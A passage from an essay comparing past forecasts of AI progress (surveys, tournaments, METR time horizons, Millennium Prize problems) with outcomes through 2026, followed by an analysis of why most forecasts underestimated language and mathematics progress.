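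The roboticist Rodney Brooks did much better on language. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he has reviewed every year since. One was about conversational agents that keep track of long-term context and do not easily fall into repeated patterns. Brooks expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was fluent and varied, but it had no memory across conversations until OpenAI began adding it in 2024. Brooks was therefore right to within a year or so, while many enthusiasts and sceptics would have missed by far more.

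He also expected a "next big thing" beyond deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) to emerge between 2023 and 2027. In a later review, he identified large language models as that next big thing. They arrived within that period, but they are a product of deep learning, the method he had expected the field to move past.

In *Rebooting AI*, published in September 2019, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued that computers could not really read. They used a scene from the children's book *Farmer Boy* in which a boy called Almanzo asks a Mr Thompson whether he has lost a pocketbook, Mr Thompson slaps his pocket, and Almanzo returns the pocketbook to him. A child can say why Mr Thompson slapped his pocket, and whether he knew about the loss before Almanzo spoke. Marcus and Davis correctly wrote that no AI at the time could reliably answer such questions.

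Marcus and Davis also expected this to remain true of systems that only found statistical patterns in more and more text. They thought researchers would have to supply common-sense knowledge and ways to reason about what a text describes. Within four years, chatbots trained mainly by next-token prediction were answering questions about scenes like this one. Marcus and Davis could reply that such a model must have formed an internal account of the scene. If so, the model formed it through training, without researchers building it in.

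Two parts of Marcus and Davis's case have held up better. Their main practical complaint was that deep learning was unreliable, and models still confidently state falsehoods. They also wanted to combine neural networks with the explicit rules of older AI, which developers now routinely do by connecting language models to proof checkers and program interpreters. In these systems, the network still does most of what Marcus and Davis thought it could not do, including deciding what to try.

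### People who expected more from scale

Good short-range forecasts were possible in this period, mostly by extending a trend. In January 2017, the AI policy researcher Brundage published about a dozen predictions with a stated confidence for each. One correct prediction, made with 95 per cent confidence, was that AI would remain well short of human level through 2017, without fluent all-purpose language. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, reported a Brier score of 0.22 for the whole set, slightly better than always saying 50 per cent. The predictions that extended measured trends did best, and those that relied on a few optimistic experts or a field's popularity did worse.

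At the end of 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported that the error of neural networks fell as a power of the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Better network designs reduced the error but hardly changed how quickly it fell with more data. For models that predicted the next word, the exponent was only about 0.07. At that rate, ten times as much data cuts the error by 15 per cent, and halving the error takes about 20,000 times as much data.

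The same numbers could support pessimism, because few people would pay for 20,000 times the data, or optimism, because nothing in the measurements suggested that improvement would stop. The general prediction that error would keep falling smoothly held up well as models grew. But like any scaling law, it did not show when a model would write a good essay or solve a Putnam problem, which the survey respondents had to guess.

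Many people also cite Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", from March 2019, as a forecast of language models' success. Sutton argued that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had beaten methods that relied on human knowledge. He drew on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and named search and learning as the two methods that could keep scaling with computation. The essay gives no dates for future progress and makes no prediction about language models, so it fails the rule. Sutton later argued that language models are limited because they lack goals, so it is awkward to credit him with foreseeing their success.

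When OpenAI announced the first GPT model in June 2018, its researchers noted that improvements in next-word prediction came with improvements on other language tasks. They had used a single machine with eight graphics processors and about five gigabytes of text, and concluded that there was a lot of room to improve by using more of both.

In February 2019, Alec Radford and colleagues speculated in the paper that introduced GPT-2 that a language model with enough capacity would begin to perform tasks that appear in its training text, such as translation or question answering, because doing so helps it predict what comes next. Their evidence was thin. GPT-2 answered only 4.1 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly, and its English-to-French translations were worse than those of basic systems. But they were encouraged that it answered about five times as many questions correctly as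 their smallest model.

This forecast was right, and it meets the rule except that it has no date. It was also bold, because the results were weak. A cautious reader in 2019 could reasonably have concluded from the 4.1 per cent result that the method did not work.

GPT-3 confirmed the speculation in May 2020, when it learned to carry out new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI's researchers had published a formula for how loss falls with scale that January, too late to count as a pre-2020 forecast. Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the gains continued as OpenAI had forecast but surprised most people. Gwern was also surprised, having suspected after several large models in 2019 and early 2020 that the curves were starting to bend, and that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and its loss still followed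 the predicted curve.

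## Forecasts made between 2020 and 2026, and their results

By mid-2020, forecasters had a published formula for how loss falls with scale, and GPT-3 as an example of what a model with lower loss could do. They still had to judge when particular abilities would appear, and many of the best-documented forecasts of this kind are about mathematics.

### The MATH benchmark

In the summer of 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9 per cent. The median forecast was 12.7 per cent for June 2022 and 52 per cent for June 2025. The forecasters' optimism surprised Steinhardt because he had expected the problems to stay hard for longer.

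The forecasts were too low. At the end of June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which scored 50.3 per cent. The forecasters had expected almost exactly this much progress to take four years, and it took one. In April 2023 researchers who fed GPT-4 its own earlier answers as hints reached 53.9 per cent, passing the 2025 forecast more than two years early. By January 2025 the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 97.3 per cent of a 500-problem sample correctly.

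The same forecasters underestimated progress on some tests and overestimated it on another. They predicted that the best model would score 57.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by June 2022, and it scored 67.5 per cent. For the same date, they predicted 70.4 per cent on a test of recognising images subtly altered to fool the program, but the best result was 66.6 per cent. The 2016 survey had also underestimated progress in language and overestimated it in some other fields.

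### Researchers and superforecasters in 2022

AI Impacts repeated its survey of machine-learning researchers in the summer of 2022 and received 738 responses. Respondents gave an even chance that by about 2060 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents in 2016 had said 2061, so the date had moved by only one year in six, even though GPT-3 was released in that time. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the 2022 survey. When AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers the same question in the autumn of 2023, their date was 2047.

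Nobody can check these dates yet. Still, a shift of 13 years in a little over one suggests that the respondents of 2022 had paid little attention to the scaling curves, which had been public for two years. (The 2023 survey also reached authors from more conferences, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

A 2022 tournament provides firmer evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in earlier tournaments). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI. One of these, QuALITY, tests AI with questions about long passages.

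| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The results surprised both groups, the superforecasters much more than the experts. How much worse the superforecasters did depends on the scoring rule. For the Olympiad, their Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, which makes the two groups look almost equally wrong. The gap is wider under log loss, at 5.4 bits against 3.5, because the experts thought the event nearly four times as likely. Progress in the same kind of model produced all four results, so they are weaker evidence than four separate surprises.

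Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking each group's median improved accuracy considerably, but even the medians did not clearly beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

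These forecasters greatly overestimated progress in green energy, so they were not simply cautious about technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

### Looking one year ahead

Short-range forecasts by people who followed the field closely were much more accurate. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025 about where AI would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the answers, compared the median forecasts with the results.

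| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

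The two nearly exact forecasts are a little less impressive than they look. OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 per cent around the time of the survey, and predicting 40 per cent is much easier from 24 than from 2. The RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and a stronger model might have scored higher.

On Cybench, some respondents seem not to have extended the existing trend, and others thought that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. The revenue forecast was low partly because it started from an outdated figure. But even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the bolder respondents assumed would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

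These respondents were unusual because half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so their good results don't show that forecasters in general had corrected themselves. Expecting such machines by 2030 didn't help much with the year's questions, since respondents who expected them later did about as well.

Progress in 2025 also fell short of some optimistic expectations. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably surpass any single human by the end of 2025, which it did not. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen good arguments for a burst of progress that might bring a 50 per cent time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, the best model METR had tested by then, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Progress was faster than the year before, with the horizon doubling about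 every 135 days instead of every 185, but there was no sudden jump.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave an even chance that by 2050 AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. At the time of the survey, mathematicians had solved one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture.

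For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) recruited 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists and staff of AI companies, to make monthly forecasts. Between August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem. The experts' median estimate was 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. Superforecasters and members of the public gave similar answers.

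The two earlier figures are close to what a forecaster would get by ignoring AI. If problems are solved at a constant rate of one every 25 years, the chance that anyone solves another is about 9 per cent by the end of 2027, 19 per cent by the end of 2030 and 46 per cent by the end of 2040. The median expert apparently expected AI to make a difference, but mostly after 2030.

A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at 30 per cent or less, and another quarter at 81 per cent or more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), those with low forecasts often argued that language models fundamentally could not do this, and several said it would take entirely new architectures. One thought that reinforcement learning might not take a model past human experts, because people have to supply problems whose answers a program can check. Those with high forecasts replied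 that mathematics is unusually easy to check, and that better language models combined with tools such as Lean would be enough.

Events settled this argument in about a year. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of liquids and gases. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on 20 November. It drew little attention because Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude, on the same day.

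Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. The next day two independent groups of mathematicians confirmed it was correct, after running it through several separate proof checkers. Mathematicians were then sure the result was true but still didn't know why. Claude's explanation in ordinary language was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times that the proof seemed to use "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. It may take months or years to learn whether any of the ideas are new.

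Those who expected the language model to succeed had assumed that it would have Lean and a mathematician to direct it. The proof does not show that the model could have succeeded if it had lacked either.

### How wrong the forecasts were

The panel's 10 per cent for 2027 will probably count as a good forecast because of the question's rules. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that the question requires the Clay Institute to accept the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication, so only a proof published by the end of 2025 could count for 2027. Mayland therefore gave 2 per cent for 2027, but 40 per cent for 2030 and 80 per cent for 2040.

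Slow recognition also explains part of the panel's low figure for 2030, since the institute took about seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture. But it can't explain all of it, because a panel that had applied the two-year rule strictly would have put the probability for 2027 close to zero, as Mayland did. The median expert put it at 10 per cent, and so was probably forecasting when a proof would be found more than when the institute would recognise it.

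A second condition is that five specialists agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis might not meet this condition. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it holds up, people did not need Claude to prove the hypothesis, although Claude's proof came first. For Navier–Stokes, some mathematicians complain that OpenAI relied more on earlier human work than it had admitted, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes (2026).

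Other forecasts came with fewer conditions and did no better. In November 2025, a question by isinlor (2020) on the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of September 2031, from 61 forecasters, for the next Millennium problem to be solved by anyone. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of December 2035, from only 17 people, but it requires an AI that works on its own and a proof in a journal. The mathematician Terence Tao, who follows AI closely, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, which was also the median in the 2023 survey and was 24 years too late.

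The most accurate public forecast came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had an obvious interest in being optimistic. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. A rival company solved it about 20 months after his remark. Mayland had treated the remark as the most important evidence on the question, while many of the panelists who gave low forecasts didn't mention it or dismissed it as corporate talk.

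One expert among these low forecasters quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems. By December 2026 the institute's president, Martin Bridson, was telling the BBC that discoveries once thought to be decades away might come much sooner. He also said that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize.

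### Forecasts overtaken within months

By 2026 many forecasters were extending the trend in METR's time horizons. Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who had come third in the AI Digest survey, did so in January. The longest 50 per cent horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a recent acceleration and forecast 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40.

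Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Less than two months after making the forecast, Cotra (2026) called it much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The evidence was still shaky then, because METR's confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But by December the strongest models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, well past Cotra's median.

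The expert panel also seems to have predicted too little progress. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it predicted the longest 80 per cent horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos.

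Between 2025 and 2026, panel members slightly raised their ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040. On the scale they used, 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 for a technology of the millennium. The average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. In the 2026 survey, the median expert thought that AI able to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation would arrive in 2050, if it arrived this century.

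Superforecasters may even have underestimated AI's progress at forecasting. In early 2026 the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to outscore superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the institute's short summary left out much of the full report. Even so, an analysis by the institute in July suggested that AI had matched superforecasters, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup against hundreds of entrants.

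### Extrapolated horizons and real work

The day after the Riemann announcement, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that some well-known forecasts were far too high. Naam compares extrapolated time horizons with figures that Google and OpenAI released about tasks their own researchers give to AI agents. Naam calculates that agents doing this work reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

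The extrapolations start from a general index of a model's ability and assume that the 80 per cent horizon doubles with every five points. They overstate the internal figures by a factor of 41 for Google and 33 for OpenAI. Naam finds a gap of more than a hundredfold for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario which forecast that agents would be finishing tasks of several months by now. The scenario has since been revised.

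The 33-fold gap can be split into two factors. The extrapolated horizon is nearly nine hours, 33 times as long as 16 minutes, but the 80 per cent horizon METR measured for the early version of Claude Mythos was about three hours. Extending the curve beyond that measurement therefore accounts for a factor of nearly three, and the difference between METR's tasks and OpenAI's accounts for a factor of about twelve. This division is rough, since the models came from different companies and different months. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and someone who knows the code well may be up to ten times faster, which could account for most of the second factor.

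Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's success rates for two ranges of task length allow a rough check. This check treats the tasks as 3 and 6 hours long, the middle of each range, and uses METR's type of curve, in which the odds of success fall as a power of task length. In March the odds were 0.30 at 3 hours and 0.15 at 6, so doubling the length halved them. In October they were 0.85 and 0.54, so doubling the length reduced them by just over a third.

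| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The October figure of 17 minutes is close to Naam's 16, and the 80 per cent horizon barely moved in seven months. But the 50 per cent horizon grew 2.6 times, which means that it doubled about every five months, roughly as fast as METR's horizons did in 2024 and 2025. Naam is therefore right that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate how much research an agent can reliably do alone. The same data give much less support to the idea that agents are improving slowly. (With only two points per curve, the 80 per cent figures are especially uncertain, because they lie far outside the range of the data.)

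The two horizons can separate like this when agents are good at some kinds of work and poor at others. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. If a quarter of all requests were of a kind that agents always failed, however short the task, their overall success rate could never reach 80 per cent, even if they did everything else perfectly.

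OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. In November its researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind its latest models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The article also cites OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. The figures understate progress if staff now give agents harder work of the same length, and overstate it if staff have learned to avoid requests that fail.

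## Why the forecasts came in low

Most of the large forecasting errors on language and mathematics were underestimates, which suggests that they had common causes. At least seven are plausible. A good explanation should also fit the forecasts that were about right or too high, such as those for computer games and laundry.

### Loss without a map to abilities

Forecasters could use scaling laws to predict how far log loss would fall, but not what a model with a given loss could do. This limitation matters most for problems with many steps. The table applies LeCun's formula to ten steps, with no chance to correct a mistake.

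| Accuracy per step | Success on ten-step problems |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising accuracy per step from 65 to 80 per cent adds about 9 points to the final score, while raising it from 80 to 95 per cent adds 49. Someone who saw only the final scores at 65 and 80 per cent and extended the line would have predicted a final score of about 20 per cent at 95, instead of 60.

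If this explanation is right, forecasts should have been furthest off on multi-step problems that models had barely begun to solve. The 2021 Hypermind forecasts fit that pattern, because they were far too low on MATH but only about ten points too low on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. But two benchmarks are not much evidence. Also, forecasters who don't know when an ability will appear should sometimes guess too early. Their guesses would lean low only if they took a score near zero to mean that the ability was far away.

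In 2020, Gwern used this gap to attack the whole profession, calling AI researchers' forecasts "an emperor sans garments". Gwern argued that researchers had no model of how progress happens, did not learn from failed predictions and cared mainly about staying respectable. As an example of how little can be learned from loss, Gwern noted that a model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" gains less than 0.02 bits per character over a model that guesses.

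Gwern also asked what abilities a further 30 per cent cut in GPT-3's loss would bring, and said "I don't know". Gwern thought GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but seems to have compared a figure in bits with one in natural logarithms. In the same units the loss fell by about a quarter, so the new abilities had come from a smaller change than Gwern thought. Researchers therefore did lack a model for predicting abilities from loss, and so did Gwern. The claim that researchers never learn is too strong, since between 2016 and 2019 the date they forecast in surveys for the Putnam competition moved almost thirty years earlier. Gwern offered little evidence about the researchers' motives.

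Some people did try to predict task performance from loss. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* plotted accuracy against log loss for the eight models of different sizes in the GPT-3 paper. Most kinds of task improved at similar rates, but on some, including arithmetic and unscrambling words, scores stayed flat and then rose sharply. The essay extended the trends with straight lines and with S-shaped curves. It favored the S-shaped curves, but warned that they were more likely to be too low than too high, because they assumed an imminent slowdown that the data did not yet show.

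### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, a definition that *Emergence* (2025) quotes. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved quickly. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), many people took this as evidence that forecasting was impossible.

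Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might be an artifact of how benchmarks are scored. If a benchmark accepts only a completely correct answer, a model that gets nine steps out of ten right scores zero, so the final score can jump even when accuracy per step rises steadily. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that smoother measures, such as the probability a model gives to the correct tokens, improve gradually over the same range of models.

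The leap still matters to anyone who needs the right answer, because one wrong step invalidates a proof. The dispute matters more to forecasters because, if Schaeffer and colleagues are right, forecasters can calculate the leap in advance by measuring individual steps in small models.

All-or-nothing scoring does not seem to explain every sudden gain in ability, though. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only after log loss falls past a certain point, and that continuous metrics "cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Olsson and colleagues on 34 transformers. After 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, every model with more than one layer abruptly got better at using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers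 measured this in log loss, so an all-or-nothing score cannot have created it. But 5 billion tokens is only 0.03 per cent of the text on which Meta trained Llama 3. A large model passes this point very early in training, so the experiment can't explain why a new large model surprised people who knew the previous one.

A tipping point in loss would help forecasters, because they can predict loss fairly well. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes a method that predicts a model's loss on one dataset from its loss on another, with up to about twenty times as much training computation. But someone has to find the tipping point first, which usually means waiting until a model passes it.

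### Slow progress as a guide

Forecasters often begin with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. This lowers a forecast whenever progress is speeding up. The 2016 survey included a question of this kind, which AI Impacts calls an "outside view". Researchers said how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If someone answered 12 years and 20 per cent, the remaining 80 per cent would take 48 years at the same pace, but only about 21 if the pace doubled every ten years from then on. The economist Robin Hanson had found that the constant-pace method gave much later dates than direct questions did.

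Superforecasters are known for careful use of base rates, which should make their forecasts worse when the pace of progress is changing. The AI results of the 2022 tournament did surprise them much more than they surprised the domain experts. The expert panel's forecasts for solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2027 and 2030 were also close to what the slow historical rate implies.

This explanation has two problems. First, the same superforecasters greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture, so they did not apply slow base rates everywhere. Second, a recent trend is also a base rate. Extending trends did about as well as the forecasters in that tournament, which suggests that the problem was the choice of period, since the past fifty years give a very different pace from the past three.

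Forecasts can also go wrong by relying on a single precedent. In a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that it had taken two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, even though the training idea looked simple in hindsight. He concluded that agents that could reliably operate a computer, for which there was less data, would also take longer than AI researchers expected. He gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028. It is too early to tell whether he was too cautious.

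### The money for computation

A forecaster can use the right scaling law and still predict too little progress by underestimating how much computation training will use. Patel writes that the computation used to train leading models had grown more than fourfold a year, or over 4,000 times in six years. If spending had stayed level and chips' performance per dollar had doubled every two years, the increase would have been eightfold. Gwern took a formula from the GPT-3 paper in which loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.048. Under that formula, the larger increase cuts the loss by about a third and the smaller one by about a tenth.

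Many researchers in 2020 did not expect anyone to pay to train much larger models. Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, and wrote that many researchers thought spending a hundred times as much was absurd. In Gwern's view, Google's laboratories had the hardware, money and people to train such models, but did not believe in scaling enough to do it.

The respondents to the 2016 survey thought computation was important. AI Impacts asked some of them to imagine that the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 over the previous decade instead of 20. The median answer was that AI would have made 50 per cent less progress. With half as much funding, the median answer was 40 per cent less. The respondents may have failed to foresee how much money would go into AI, but the survey had no question about this.

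The closest thing to a direct test is a tournament on AI progress that Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, paid Metaculus to run. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that forecasters had instead overestimated growth in computing. But those questions covered measures such as the price of processing power and the total capacity of the world's top 500 supercomputers. As Prieto points out, those machines mostly run scientific simulations, and some have no graphics processors. Without a good set of early forecasts of what AI companies would spend, this explanation remains plausible but largely untested. The low forecasts of AI companies' revenue for 2025 support it indirectly, since revenue helps to pay for computation.

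### What people find hard

The best-supported explanation is that forecasters judged how hard a task would be for machines by how hard it is for people. People need little training to fold laundry, while most mathematics students could not earn a top score in the Putnam competition. The researchers surveyed in 2016 accordingly gave even odds that machines would fold laundry within 5.5 years, and expected top Putnam scores and publishable theorems to come decades later.

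AI matched the best Putnam entrants after nine years, but folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee was still a forecast after ten. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil predicted that in 2027 AI would control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

This explanation accounts for forecasts that were too high as well as those that were too low, whereas general pessimism would explain only the low ones. People find folding clothes easy because they have practised handling objects since infancy, but hardly any of that skill is written down for a model to learn from. Mathematics is easier for models than people expect, since most of it is written down and a program can check the answers. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* describes the temptation to assume that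 machines can't solve a problem until they reason as people do, because people can observe only the reasoning they would use themselves.

Driverless vehicles are a less clear case. The median respondent in 2016 gave even odds that machines would be able to do a truck driver's job within ten years. Most trucks still have drivers, though slow adoption could partly explain this. In May 2022, Gwern predicted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that self-driving cars would make no major progress over the next two years, however well robots did, because cars could not run the largest models on board and driving demands extreme reliability. People also find it hard to drive for years without a serious accident, so the delay may have less to do with human intuitions about difficulty than with how few mistakes the public will accept.

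The same habit can make people expect too much when an AI succeeds at something difficult. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel recalled asking Sanderson, who makes popular math videos, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a human can. Sanderson had answered that it would be one more benchmark, and he was right, since AI reached gold in 2025 but still couldn't do most jobs.

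### A method that kept changing

Many forecasts about language models were really about one way of building and using them. The blogger nost (2021) gave unusually full reasons for such a forecast in *larger language models may disappoint you*. nost predicted that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would make the strengths of smaller models more reliable without adding new ones, and would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning, from which "little will come".

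Nost accepted that loss would keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of human abilities. The disagreement was about how much smarter each affordable increase in scale would make a model. Nost also doubted the evidence that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. Researchers tested GPT-3 by putting examples in its prompt, so a larger model could score higher by being better at recognizing which task they meant, even if it was no better at the task itself.

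But nost also argued that prompting greatly understates what a model can do, for the same reason that GPT-2's wrong sums were weak evidence against it. On most tasks in the GPT-3 paper, BERT-Large, an older model about 500 times smaller, did about as well after training on examples as GPT-3 did when prompted. By that reasoning, nobody knew what GPT-3 could do with suitable training, so a forecast that it would reason poorly should have been very uncertain. In a note published with the unfinished draft in November 2021, nost said they no longer fully endorsed every claim in it.

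As a claim about scale alone, nost's view of larger models can fairly be defended by attributing the progress in reasoning to reinforcement learning, tools and verifiers. That defence does not extend to predictions of what AI would do, because developers were always free to add these things.

*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written less than a year later, did better because it assumed that methods would change. It said people still used language models in "extremely dumb ways", and expected large gains from having them reason in text and train on their own best answers. It also suggested that automated theorem proving might be about to improve suddenly. But its author expected large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, and later called this the essay's most important wrong prediction. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months after the essay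 appeared.

If forecasters went wrong by assuming a fixed method, their errors should be largest where a new method works best. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, where progress exceeded the forecasts by the most. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) points out that developers first built reasoning models for school mathematics and simple programming problems, and that the models are now useful in many other fields.

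Even the first stage of training changed in ways other than scale. Patel describes a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared public datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, mainly because researchers had become better at filtering text and generating artificial examples. However, changes in method cannot explain the surprise at GPT-3, which was a much larger version of GPT-2 with nearly the same design.

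### Arguments used as vetoes

Someone who believes that language models cannot reason, or cannot learn about the world from text, may give a forecast close to zero without considering dates or trends. This should produce some forecasts that are very confident and wrong, and a wide gap between the forecasts of people who hold this belief and those of people who don't.

LeCun was very confident in his claim about the pushed table, as were Bender and Koller in theirs about simple sums, and both claims turned out to be wrong. The 2025 panel was deeply divided over the Millennium problems.

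Forecasters can also use a structural argument as a reason to expect delay. In 2025 Patel thought the main weakness of language models was that they did not improve with practice the way an employee does. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next. He saw no obvious way to add this kind of learning to existing models, but he still gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. He reasoned that seven years is a long time in AI, since OpenAI had released the first GPT only seven years earlier.

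Claims that a task is impossible explain the most famous misses better than the typical ones. The 2016 forecasts for the Putnam math competition, for example, put success far too late but did not treat it as impossible. The effect of such claims on forecasts is also hard to measure, because critics who make them seldom give a date or a probability. People tend to remember the critics' most vivid examples, which are also the easiest to refute.

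### The wording of the question

In the 2016 survey, some researchers named years and others gave probabilities for fixed dates. If the two groups held the same views, a task with a median forecast of ten years in the first group should get a 50 per cent probability of happening within ten years in the second.

| Task | Median years until an even chance | Median chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
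| Song good enough for the US Top 40 | 10 | 27.5% |
| Song that passes for a new one by Taylor Swift | 10 | 60% |
| Simple Python programs | 10 | 50% |
| High-school history essay | 7 | 25% |
| Folding laundry | 5.5 | 55% |

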